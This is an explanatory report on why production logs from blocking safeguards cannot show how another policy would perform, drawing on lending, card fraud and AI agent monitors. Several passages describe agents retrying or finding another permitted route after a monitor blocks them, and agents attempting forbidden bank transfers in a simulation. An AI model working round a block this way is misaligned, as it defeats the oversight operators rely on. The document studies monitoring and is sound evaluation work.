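# Selective and Delayed Outcome Labels in Deployed AI Decision Systems: Why Production Outcomes Do Not Show What Another Policy Would Have Done

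## What production data record and what a policy comparison needs

Many organisations now use an automated safeguard to check requests before an AI system acts on them. A bank's fraud model scores payments before the money leaves, and a monitor scores an AI agent's commands before they run. The safeguard allows the action, blocks it, or sends it to a human reviewer, who approves or rejects it. The policy is the rule for choosing whether to allow, block or review each case. The logging policy is the one in force when the system recorded its data, and it affects every figure an operator can get from those records.

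After allowing an action, the operator may learn, often months later, that harm followed. For example, a customer may dispute a payment, or an engineer may trace a deleted database to a command. The outcome label records whether harm followed, but it is a proxy and can miss the actual harm. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this gap outcome measurement error in *Ground(less) Truth*. In criminal justice, for instance, re-arrest commonly serves as the label for reoffending. A blocked action has no label because it has no such outcome to observe.

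This matters little until someone proposes to change the policy. Anyone who must approve the change, or check a claim that it would help, wants to know what would happen under the new policy but has only records made under the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the core of the problem to evaluation data that come from the same decision system one is trying to improve.

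### Two potential outcomes, one record

Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes. For each case, Y(allow) is 1 if harm would follow if the action were allowed, and 0 otherwise. Y(block) is defined the same way for blocking the action. Both values exist before the decision, and the decision determines which one can be observed. The other is called the counterfactual outcome.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit under two alternative treatments. In one of his examples, flicking a light switch on and then off seems to show both outcomes, but this assumes that nothing else about the room changed between the two flicks. An operator who blocks a request on Monday, then releases the same request on Friday and watches what happens, makes a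 similar assumption.

Holland's statistical approach to the problem estimates an average over a population instead of an effect for a single case. The cases that received each treatment provide information about that treatment's average outcome. He adds that how cases come to receive one treatment or the other is very important. A safeguard's selection is very poorly suited to this purpose because the safeguard is designed to block the cases that look worst.

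A case sent to review leads to Y(allow) if the reviewer approves it and Y(block) if the reviewer rejects it, so review adds no third potential outcome. It does add uncertainty about what the reviewer would have decided. D'Amour points out that an analyst can run a model on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but can't do the same with a loan officer. Evaluating a new policy that sends different cases to reviewers therefore requires estimating the reviewers' decisions as well as the harm.

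Y(block) is usually treated more simply. In D'Amour's lending example, a refused application has a known, fixed outcome because someone without a loan cannot default on it. The running example below likewise sets Y(block) to 0 for every request. This convention about what counts as harm is not always a good one, because blocking can itself cause harm, for example by stopping a rent payment. An operator who cares about such harm has to measure it separately.

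As D'Amour spells out, the notation also assumes that a case's outcome depends on the decision it received, not on who or what made that decision, and that the outcome does not depend on decisions in other cases. An AI agent that tries another route after being blocked violates the second assumption, because it would not have made the next request without the earlier block. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related complication, in which a decision-maker may change people's behavior by publishing a scoring model and sees outcomes only for those who score above the threshold.

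### The harm rate of a policy and the figure on the dashboard

The harm rate of a policy π is an average over all N cases that reach the system:

harm rate(π) = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ(aᵢ(π))

Here aᵢ(π) is the final action, allow or block, that case i would receive under π after any review. Both the sum and N include the cases that π blocks. Comparing two policies on harm means comparing their averages over the same cases.

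A dashboard built from outcome labels shows something else:

labelled harm rate = recorded harms ÷ cases with a label

The denominator of a rate computed from production outcomes leaves out every blocked case and changes whenever the policy changes. Selective labels are outcome labels that exist only where the decision went a particular way, such as "allow". Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where they explain that earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed, so the labelled cases are not a random sample of the population. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer observes job performance only for the candidates it hires.

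A label can be missing in different senses, depending on the application. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two readings. The label may exist for every case but stay hidden for rejected ones, or it may exist only if the case is accepted. Malware in a quarantined attachment fits the first reading, since an analyst can open the file and check, whereas default on a loan that the bank never made fits the second, since there is no repayment record to inspect.

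Storing missing labels as zeros can make the problem worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true label and Z is 1 if the selection let it appear and 0 if not. Taken literally, that formula records every unlabelled case as 0, the same value as an allowed case that went well. A model trained on these labels would predict that the requests most like the blocked ones are safe.

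### A running example

Suppose an AI system receives 100,000 requests and a classifier gives each one a risk score. The logging policy allows 90,000 automatically, blocks 4,000 automatically and sends 6,000 to reviewers, who approve 4,500 and reject 1,500. All the numbers are invented. The reader can see the column of harms that would follow if the system allowed every request, but the evaluator has only the last column. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every label has arrived and that each harm has been matched to the right request.

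| What happened to the request | Requests | Harms if all were allowed | Rate if allowed | Harms in the evaluator's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed automatically | 90,000 | 450 | 0.5% | 450 |
| Reviewed and approved | 4,500 | 90 | 2% | 90 |
| Reviewed and rejected | 1,500 | 300 | 20% | no labels |
| Blocked automatically, lower-scored half | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | no labels |
| Blocked automatically, higher-scored half | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | no labels |
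| Total | 100,000 | 2,040 | 2.04% | 540, from 94,500 labelled requests |

The dashboard shows 540 harms in 94,500 labelled requests, or 0.57%. The logging policy's harm rate is 540 in 100,000, or 0.54%, because a blocked request counts as harmless. With no safeguards, the rate would be 2.04%, because 27% of the 5,500 unlabelled requests would have led to harm. The dashboard figure is therefore close to the harm rate of the policy in force but far below the rate without safeguards.

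The labelled rate can also change when the amount of harm does not. Suppose the operator starts blocking another 10,000 requests, all harmless, that it currently allows. There are still 540 harms, and the harm rate stays at 0.54%. But the labelled rate on the dashboard rises to 0.64%, because the denominator has shrunk to 84,500, and a manager who watches only that number would conclude that safety had got worse. The opposite error is also possible. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* notes that a policy tuned to reduce disparity between groups among accepted people can learn to mask the disparity in the whole population.

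Two candidate policies serve as test cases throughout. The stricter policy follows the logging policy but also blocks the 2,000 highest-scored requests now allowed automatically. The laxer policy releases the 2,000 lowest-scored requests now blocked automatically, the lower-scored half in the table. A real operator might well send these borderline requests to reviewers, but blocking or releasing them outright keeps the reviewers' unknown verdicts out of the comparison.

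The laxer policy would add 200 harms, bringing the total to 740 and the harm rate to 0.74%. The evaluator, unlike the reader, cannot see this, although the logs already contain a label for every request that the stricter policy would newly block.

The harm rate is also not enough to judge a policy, because blocking every request would bring it to zero. A comparison also needs the number of harmless requests each policy stops, and that number depends on Y(allow) for blocked requests too. In the example, the logging policy stops 4,000 harmless requests and prevents 1,500 harms, but the records contain neither figure. D'Amour observes that in lending the two kinds of error often fall on different people, with the lender bearing most of the visible loss from a bad loan and the applicant bearing most of the unseen harm from a wrongful refusal. An organisation that looks only at its own losses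 will tend to miss the errors that mainly hurt others.

### Current harm, classifier accuracy and the effect of another policy

How much harm occurs now, how accurate the classifier is, and what would happen under a different policy are separate questions, but people who argue over a safeguard often use the answer to one as though it answered another.

The current amount of harm is the easiest quantity to get from production records because counting it requires no counterfactual outcomes. In the example, the evaluator can count 540. In practice, late labels and harms that nobody traces to a decision make the count too low.

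Even measuring the classifier's accuracy requires information that the logs do not contain. Its detection rate is the share of would-be harms that it flags, either by blocking the request or by sending it to review. Of the 2,040 requests that would lead to harm, it flags 1,590, or 78%. An analyst who uses only labelled cases finds 540 harms, of which the classifier had sent 90 to review, and reports a detection rate of 17%. This estimate is too low largely because most of the would-be harms that the classifier flagged have no labels.

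Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks do not have this problem. Guerdan and colleagues separate tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it does not. Whether a photograph contains a triangle does not depend on what anyone does with the model's answer, so a test set can hold the truth for every item. A payment, by contrast, can turn out to be fraudulent only if somebody allows it. They also distinguish selective labels from two complications that often accompany them. Past decisions may have favoured some kinds of case over others, and a factor missing from the data may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a reviewer may have telephoned the customer before rejecting a payment and learned something that is not in the log.

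Even perfect knowledge of a classifier's accuracy would not show what another policy would cause, because that also depends on the decisions made. The logging policy and both candidates use the same classifier and scores, but their harm rates differ because they act on the scores differently. Accuracy can be an even poorer guide to outcomes when people make the final decision. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe an employment service that randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations on training programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored them. The paper also cites an observational study of a school early-warning system in Wisconsin that found weak or no effects on student success. It proposes treating a deployed prediction system as a change of policy and keeping predictions, decisions and outcomes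 separate when evaluating it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) judge a decision by whether it matches the potential outcome under the lenient option, here Y(allow). Blocking is correct if allowing would have led to harm, and otherwise allowing is correct. This lets them grade a human, a human with an AI recommendation and an AI alone on one scale. In their own trial, a risk score for bail hearings did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Under this definition, the missing values are exactly those of Y(allow) for blocked cases.

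Confusing these questions can lead to large errors in estimating harm. Suppose an operator reasons that only 0.57% of requests lead to harm, so releasing another 2,000 should add about 11 harms. In the example, it adds 200. The operator has applied a harm rate from requests that the logging policy allowed as safe enough to requests that it blocked as too dangerous. Comparing two policies requires Y(allow) and Y(block) only for the cases where the final actions differ, here 2,000 out of 100,000, and those can easily be the cases without labels.

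### How far monitoring practice has got

Operators have no settled procedure to follow for this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems as "nascent".

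Their evidence comes from workshops and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. These add up to 216, although the text gives the total as over 250. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. This method is suited to listing what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations from attendees come from notes.

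Several of the difficulties directly affect policy comparison. Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring tools and methods, and said it is often unclear what to measure. Rao and colleagues list missing ground-truth data as a barrier to checking whether a system still works as intended, and quote Dolin and co-authors, who describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Rao and colleagues also list the burden of tracking performance over long periods as a barrier, and the lack of systematic tools for comparing models as a gap. One attendee complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results altogether.

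All of this treats a missing label mainly as a problem of money or time. But waiting does not produce a label for a blocked request, and in many applications a larger labelling budget does not either. The NIST document lists open questions about who should monitor, what, how often, why and with which metrics, but none about what would have happened if the actions a safeguard stopped had gone ahead.

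## Blocked actions leave no outcome to measure

A short calculation explains why production records cannot answer that question, however many of them an operator collects. Let q be the share of requests that went ahead, whether automatically or after a reviewer's approval, and let p₁ be the share of those that led to harm. Let p₀ be the share of the stopped requests that would have led to harm if the system had let them through. Without any safeguard,

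harm rate = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

In the running example, the evaluator can calculate from the log that q is 94.5% and p₁ is 0.57%, but cannot calculate p₀, which is 27%. The log would be the same if p₀ were zero or 100%, but the harm rate without safeguards would be 0.54% in the first case and 6.04% in the second.

Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when different values of it fit the same data equally well. Ten times as much data of the same kind would give the evaluator a more precise estimate of p₁ but no better estimate of p₀. A dashboard can therefore show a very tight margin of error around 0.57% and still be useless for judging blocked requests.

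Missing outcomes can even hide which of two options is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a small example in which only a quarter of a population has labels, half of them 0 and half 1, and nothing else distinguishes the cases. A predictor that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 are each wrong on half the labelled cases. Mansouri scores predictors by their average loss over the worst half of all cases. If every hidden label is 0, the first predictor scores 0.25 and the second scores 1. If every hidden label is 1, the scores swap, even though the records are identical.

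Detailed records of each request do not alone make up for the missing outcomes of blocked requests. A model trained on production labels learns p₁(x), the harm rate among requests with characteristics x that went ahead. Here x is everything the log contains about a request, such as its risk score, the account and the type of action. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that people usually want such a model to predict the harm rate among all requests with those characteristics, including blocked ones.

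Using p₁(x) in place of p₀(x) requires that no unrecorded factor (an unobserved confounder) influenced both the decision and the outcome. It also requires overlap, meaning that every decision the new policy would take had a chance above zero under the logging policy for the same kind of case. Automatic blocking usually breaks overlap, because a classifier that blocks everything above a certain score leaves no labelled requests above that score. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model can predict how such defendants would behave if released only by extrapolating from other people.

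### Why the stricter policy is easier to judge

Missing outcomes matter only where two policies act differently, and the log has a label for each of the 2,000 requests that the stricter policy would newly block. Suppose 150 of them led to harm. The stricter policy would then have cut total harms from 540 to 390, but it would also have blocked 1,850 harmless requests, or about 12 for each harm avoided. The counts of harmful and harmless requests come from observed outcomes, so the evaluator needs no assumption about p₀. The comparison still assumes that the labels are complete and that a blocked request causes no harm.

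The laxer policy would release 2,000 requests that have no labels. The log is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 2,000 additional harms. The worst-case bounds later in this report start from that range.

Many real proposals both add blocks and remove them. A new classifier typically blocks some requests that the old one allowed and allows some that the old one blocked. Testing it only on production labels counts the harms its new blocks prevent but misses the harms its new releases cause. Suppose an operator adopts both candidate changes at once, blocking the 2,000 riskiest allowed requests and releasing the 2,000 least risky blocked ones. An evaluator who scores this combined policy on labelled requests finds 150 fewer harms and no new ones. The total actually rises from 540 to 590, because the released requests cause 200 harms that do not appear in the old log.

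Because of this asymmetry, an operator who requires evidence before every change can find it for tightening the policy but not for loosening it, so mistaken blocks tend to persist. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* describes the cost of rejection as "unknowable" for this reason. It also cites a result by Kilbertus and co-authors that a deterministic policy, such as a fixed score threshold, may make later policies worse than they could have been. They propose accepting some cases at random.

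### Three substitutes for the missing rate

To estimate harm under the laxer policy, an evaluator will usually use a harm rate from another source. The true number of harms is 200, and three common substitute rates all give estimates far from it.

| What the evaluator assumes about the 2,000 released requests | Assumed harm rate | Predicted extra harms |
|---|---|---|
| Every block prevented a harm | 100% | 2,000 |
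| They resemble automatically allowed requests | 0.5% | 10 |
| They resemble requests that reviewers approved | 2% | 40 |
| Truth, hidden from the evaluator | 10% | 200 |

Counting every block as a prevented harm treats the classifier's prediction as an outcome. An operator makes this mistake if it reports its 4,000 automatic blocks as 4,000 prevented harms when they actually prevented only 1,200. The count can also be wrong because a safeguard may block an action without evaluating it.

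*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests an AI reviewer on the same operation with and without valid permission. The test set had 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. In one configuration, which asked a small language model for a structured written review, the system blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but the reviewer had correctly denied only 22 of them. For the other 58, it returned output that the software could not use, so the system blocked the action by default. The system also blocked 70 of the 80 lawful requests. Forcing the model's output into a fixed format reduced the total number of blocks from 150 to 89. The system still blocked every forbidden request and now allowed 71 lawful ones.

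Jing and colleagues also tested a second reviewer behind a fairly accurate first one, using 1,215 requests from public access-control examples. The second reviewer blocked one request that the first had wrongly approved, along with 171 lawful ones. Counting every additional block as a prevented violation would have given a total of 172 instead of one. The first test was designed so that half of its requests were forbidden, so its proportions are a poor estimate of those in ordinary traffic. If forbidden requests are rarer in production, as one would expect, an even larger share of blocks will be mistaken unless the reviewer rarely stops lawful requests.

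De-Arteaga and colleagues defend a more careful version of the same assumption. They propose using the experts' judgment as the label only where experts almost always decide the same way, because they argue that such consistency usually reflects knowledge. They tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, taking the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Outcomes are missing for calls that staff chose not to investigate. In a version of the data with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that staff would confidently have screened out, and testing it on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem. The method does not show that the experts were right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for later work the case in which experts agree because they share a misconception.

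Using the harm rate of automatically allowed requests instead errs in the opposite direction, as does predicting only 11 extra harms from the dashboard's 0.57%. This substitute becomes less accurate the better the classifier separates dangerous requests from safe ones.

The 2% harm rate among reviewer-approved requests is not a reliable estimate for the laxer policy, even though the classifier had found those requests suspicious too. It covers only the requests left after reviewers rejected the ones that worried them, which in the example were 1,500 requests with a harm rate of 20%. The laxer policy would release requests that no reviewer had seen.

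A more thoughtful evaluator might use the labelled requests closest in score to the ones the laxer policy would release. Those are the 2,000 requests that the stricter policy would block, and 7.5% of them led to harm. That rate predicts 150 extra harms, which is much closer to 200 but still too low, because risk keeps rising with the score. The log does not show how much it rises. For the higher-scored half of the blocked requests, the same rate would predict 150 harms, but the actual number is 1,000.

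### What lenders learned from reject inference

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades because they have a strong financial interest in knowing whether they turned away good customers. Reject inference means guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and using those guesses to build or test a credit-scoring model (a scorecard).

Reject inference methods differ mainly in how they guess the outcomes of refused applicants. The crudest labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the refused ones, and labels those whose scores cross a threshold as defaulters. Plain augmentation sorts applicants into bands by score and gives more weight to accepted applicants in bands where the bank refused many people, without adding any labels. Parcelling also uses score bands, but it assigns defaults to refused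 applicants at a rate that the analyst sets. *RMT-Net* (2022) describes that rate as the default probability in each band, adjusted by the credit modeller, and *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) says that the statistician chooses the distribution from which the missing labels come. Heckman-type models, named after the economist James Heckman, estimate the acceptance decision and the default together. This allows for unrecorded factors but requires assumptions about how they are distributed.

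Methods based on scores or weights assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics, or p₀(x) = p₁(x) in the notation above. Parcelling lets the analyst assume a different default rate for refused applicants, but the results then depend on that choice. Because parcelling applies the chosen rate to thousands of individual records, the assumed outcomes can look like observed data.

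The lack of outcomes can also lead to circular checks. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, trained a scorecard on approved applicants and applied it to 264 refused ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium and none low, and the paper concludes that the refusals rested on genuine credit risk. This may well be true, but nobody observed any repayments or defaults among the 264, so a scorecard that was wrong about refused applicants could have given the same result.

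Results in practice are mixed at best. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* reports that augmentation and parcelling gave results very close to those from accepted applicants alone, sometimes slightly better, sometimes slightly worse. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit questionable and advises care.

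With a few exceptions, these studies could not settle the matter because they had no outcomes for refused applicants either. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists one exception, a 2007 study by Banasik and Crook in which the rejects' outcomes were known. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative test, using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data included 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that the company had approved at random, including some it would normally have refused. The default rate was 39% among the accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample. Since the random sample also included people the scorecard would have accepted, the rate among those it would have refused was presumably higher still.

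Kozodoi and colleagues used these loans to check how well each method predicted a scorecard's real performance. Estimates of the default rate among applicants the scorecard would accept were typically off by 3.6 percentage points when based only on previously accepted applicants. Reweighting those applicants to resemble the whole population reduced the error slightly, to 3.2 points. The team's own method, Bayesian evaluation, takes a default probability for each refused applicant from an existing scorecard, draws random labels from those probabilities many times, and averages the results. It reduced the error to 1.3 points. On a standard measure of how well a scorecard ranks applicants by risk, the error fell from 0.123 to 0.011.

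This success is consistent with the identification argument, because the existing scorecard supplied a guess about p₀(x) that was good enough to help at Monedo. Kozodoi and colleagues know this only because they had the random sample. A lender without one could not have told whether the guess was good. In their simulations, the same method removed only about half of the error from evaluating on accepted applicants alone, which predicted a default rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 21%. The method also became less accurate when decisions depended on a hidden characteristic, though it still did better than ignoring the refused applicants. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so hidden characteristics probably mattered less there than at lenders where staff often overrule the model.

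Inferred labels helped less when used to train a better scorecard. Of nine methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried on the Monedo data, only four ranked ahead of ignoring refused applicants. Labelling all refused applicants as defaulters did worst, raising the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 31.4%. The best method, also the researchers' own, lowered it to 22.1%. It adds labels only for refused applicants who are fairly similar to accepted ones. This suggests that inference is more useful just beyond the threshold than far above it, and so more useful for the laxer policy than for a proposal to release every blocked request.

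The team also estimated how much profit each improvement added, assuming that loans averaged $375 and that defaults lost an average of half the amount due. Better training added about $3 per loan. Better evaluation, which they used to choose how many applicants to accept, added about $29. Choosing an acceptance rate means comparing policies, so most of the money lost to selective labels in this example came from misjudging policies. These figures come from one lender and from researchers testing their own methods.

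Some statisticians have tried to avoid assuming that accepted and refused applicants are alike by using a shadow variable, which predicts default but does not affect acceptance once default and the other characteristics are taken into account. If such a variable exists, its distribution among accepted and refused applicants provides information about the missing outcomes. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a study of this kind that he had co-written in 2013. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The original study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had almost no influence on acceptance. Bücker found that it had almost no power to predict default either. After the weighting that the method requires, the accepted applicants provided about as much information as 154 equally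 weighted cases.

None of the other 12 characteristics would have done better. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but the bank had relied on it when deciding whom to accept. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American online lender. He explains that a lender trying to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them, so no strong predictor is left unused. The same should apply to a safeguard that uses every available sign of danger.

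In some fields, the outcome can still be measured after a blocked action because it happens whatever the decision. A trading program can keep recording the price of something it declined to buy, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* measures the outcomes of rejected trades this way.

### What an AI agent does after a block

The discussion so far assumes that a block ends the attempt, as it mostly does when a bank refuses a loan. An AI agent can continue its task after a block. It may retry, choose another tool, or return to what the user wanted, though it may also give up. If a later attempt causes harm, that harm appears in the log under a different entry from the blocked action.

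This weakens even the easy half of the comparison. The stricter policy appeared to prevent 150 harms, but it would prevent only 120 if agents reached the same harmful result by another permitted route in 30 of those cases. The labels from the original requests don't include this effect, because the logging policy allowed those requests and the agents had no reason to look for another route.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tracked what agents did after the point of intervention. They tested agents on 14 tasks with and without AttriGuard, a guardrail meant to stop outside text from taking control of an agent's actions. They ran each task five times with each of three kinds of outside text, for 420 runs in total. When the outside text conflicted with the user's instructions, the unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without the guardrail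 and in 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was wide, from about 4 to 43 percentage points, because the 14 tasks are the independent units and repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one.

Outcomes after individual blocks varied widely. The guardrail blocked 13 unauthorised actions in the runs with conflicting text, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and in all nine runs the user never got the intended result. The convention that a blocked request causes no harm fits the 12 recoveries but leaves out the results users lost to the nine mistaken blocks. The researchers had predicted that the guardrail would cause a larger loss of authorised results when outside text conflicted with the user's instructions than when it agreed with them, but the observed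 difference was in the opposite direction. A high rate of blocking is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks will fail.

Ahad and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the guardrail, so they could compare final results directly, including whatever the agents did after a block. Production logs contain no second run for comparison. An operator can still link all the requests in a task and count harm per task instead of per request. This prevents a block from counting as a success when the same task ends in harm a few steps later, but the operator still cannot tell how the task would have gone under another policy.

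The rate of blocked attempts can also differ from the rate of violations when the system allows them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two language models access to a simulated bank with a limit on transfers. The system blocked forbidden transfers in one setting and recorded but allowed them in another. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the system blocked them and completed a violation in 41% when the system allowed them.

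Yu and colleagues conclude that measuring only completed violations understates risk, because a guardrail can hide how often an agent tries to break the rules. That is a fair point about the agent, but counting blocked attempts can overstate how many violations would occur without the guardrail. Here, assuming that every blocked attempt would have succeeded would have given twice the true rate. The two rates come from separate runs, and an agent may behave differently once the system starts blocking it. Both models are also old and the money was simulated, so the two-to-one ratio is not a reliable estimate for an operator's own system.

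## How human-reviewed cases differ from automatic ones

Human-reviewed requests are a poor stand-in for automatically allowed or automatically blocked ones, although an evaluator may want to use reviewers' verdicts as labels because blocked requests leave no outcomes. In the running example, 390 of the 6,000 reviewed requests (6.5%) would have led to harm if allowed, compared with 0.5% of automatically allowed requests and 30% of automatically blocked ones.

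### Why a case goes to a reviewer

Most cases reach a reviewer because the classifier could not settle them, but staffing also affects which cases are reviewed. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system in which investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring alerts if too many prove false, so they check the transactions that the model ranks as riskiest. If the bank hired more investigators, they would also check less suspicious transactions, and the fraud rate among reviewed cases would fall even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists investigators and automatic escalations as two sources of labels and warns that both introduce selection bias because their labels are late or incomplete.

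Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, review a different selection of cases. In its automatic mode, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the user takes over approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The actions that users then judge come from sessions in which the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, so their harm rate would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary sessions.

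### What reviewers know, decide and change

Reviewers often know things that aren't in the log, such as what a cardholder told them by phone. Two payments with the same risk score can therefore get different verdicts for a good reason that no analyst can see afterwards. Suppose the operator in the running example proposes to drop review and allow all 6,000 requests automatically. An evaluator who applied the 2% harm rate of approved requests to all 6,000 would predict 120 harms, but the true number is 390.

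With a coding agent, the missing information may be what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or tool output. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) had not mentioned overwriting the code's shared history. The user knows whether the request included that, but the written record may not show this.

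A verdict is also a judgement and may be wrong. Reviewers in the example rejected 1,500 requests, of which only 300 would have led to harm, and approved 90 that did. If the evaluator used rejections as harm labels, 80% of the "harmful" cases would be harmless. Verdicts are more trustworthy when they rest on confirmed facts. If a cardholder confirms that she never made a payment, the investigator learns almost exactly what the outcome label is meant to record, but a reviewer who rejects a command because it looks risky has not confirmed that it would cause harm. An operator can distinguish these kinds of verdict by recording the reason for each one.

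*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) develops the earlier proposal to use experts' decisions as labels where experts agree. Organisations usually record only one expert's decision per case, so the method has to infer agreement. It trains a model to predict the decisions, then estimates how much each prediction depends on any single expert. It checks for this dependence because experts differ in leniency and don't see a random selection of cases; night-shift staff, for instance, may get different calls. Experts may also agree because they share a mistake, which the method cannot detect.

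Human verdicts can be worth keeping even when outcomes are available. Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline try to judge whether a child is at risk, but the deployed model was trained on whether the authorities later removed the child from the home. Some children at risk need help without removal, and for them the call worker's decision can contain information that the outcome label misses.

Some cases may have no single right answer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe. Agreement among all three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Because one model played all three roles, this is weak evidence about how much real reviewers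 disagree.

Review can change the outcome even when the reviewer lets the case proceed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a social worker's visit may reduce the risk to a child, so a good outcome after a visit doesn't mean the child would have been safe without one. In card fraud, the bank blocks a card as soon as an investigator confirms fraud, which keeps later fraudulent payments out of the data. Customers can also appeal a rejection, so it may not be final.

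The running example assumes that a request has the same outcome whether it is approved by a reviewer or automatically. Suppose instead that reviewers had phoned customers and talked 45 of them out of payments that would have ended in harm, but the log still lists those payments as approved. Without review, the harm rate among the 4,500 approved requests would then have been 3% rather than the 2% in the log.

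### Quick labels and slow labels in card fraud

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied what happens when a bank trains its fraud model on both kinds of label. Investigators quickly label the small number of transactions that the model flagged. Labels for the rest come later. Cardholders dispute some payments after checking their statements, and once enough time has passed, the bank treats the undisputed ones as genuine. These slow labels are far more numerous, but they are out of date by the time they arrive, and they count unnoticed fraud as genuine payments.

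The researchers replayed historical transactions from European cardholders, about 55 million in the larger dataset, which covered ten months of 2014 and 2015. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that slow labels arrived after a week. Each day, they trained models on different sets of labels and measured what share of the alerted transactions were fraudulent. They also measured how well each model ranked all transactions, using the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

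| Labels used for training | Share of alerts that were fraud | AUC over all transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Slow labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
| Both, in two separate models with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |

Training one model on both the investigators' labels and the delayed labels gave worse alerts than using the investigators' labels alone, because the delayed labels far outnumbered them. Training a separate model on each source and averaging their scores gave the best alerts. The model trained only on investigated cases was good at picking out suspicious transactions to check but the worst at ranking all transactions. Its training data included few ordinary payments, so it had learned to distinguish fraud mainly from legitimate transactions that resemble it.

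As a benchmark, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also trained a model on labels for every transaction from the most recent week, which no real bank would have. This model ranked transactions best overall, with an AUC of 0.96, but only 63% of its alerts were fraud. More representative labels therefore improved the overall ranking but made the alerts less accurate.

They then tried importance weighting, a standard statistical remedy that gives more weight to labelled cases of a kind that is rarely labelled. With weighting, the share of alerts that were fraud fell from 73% to 68% for the model trained on investigators' labels, and from 73% to 59% in a second dataset. They attribute this to the fact that the transactions most likely to be fraud are also the most likely to be investigated, so weighting reduced their influence on the model. Weighting helped when they instead labelled a random selection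 of transactions above €500, so that a recorded characteristic and chance, rather than suspicion, determined which transactions got labels.

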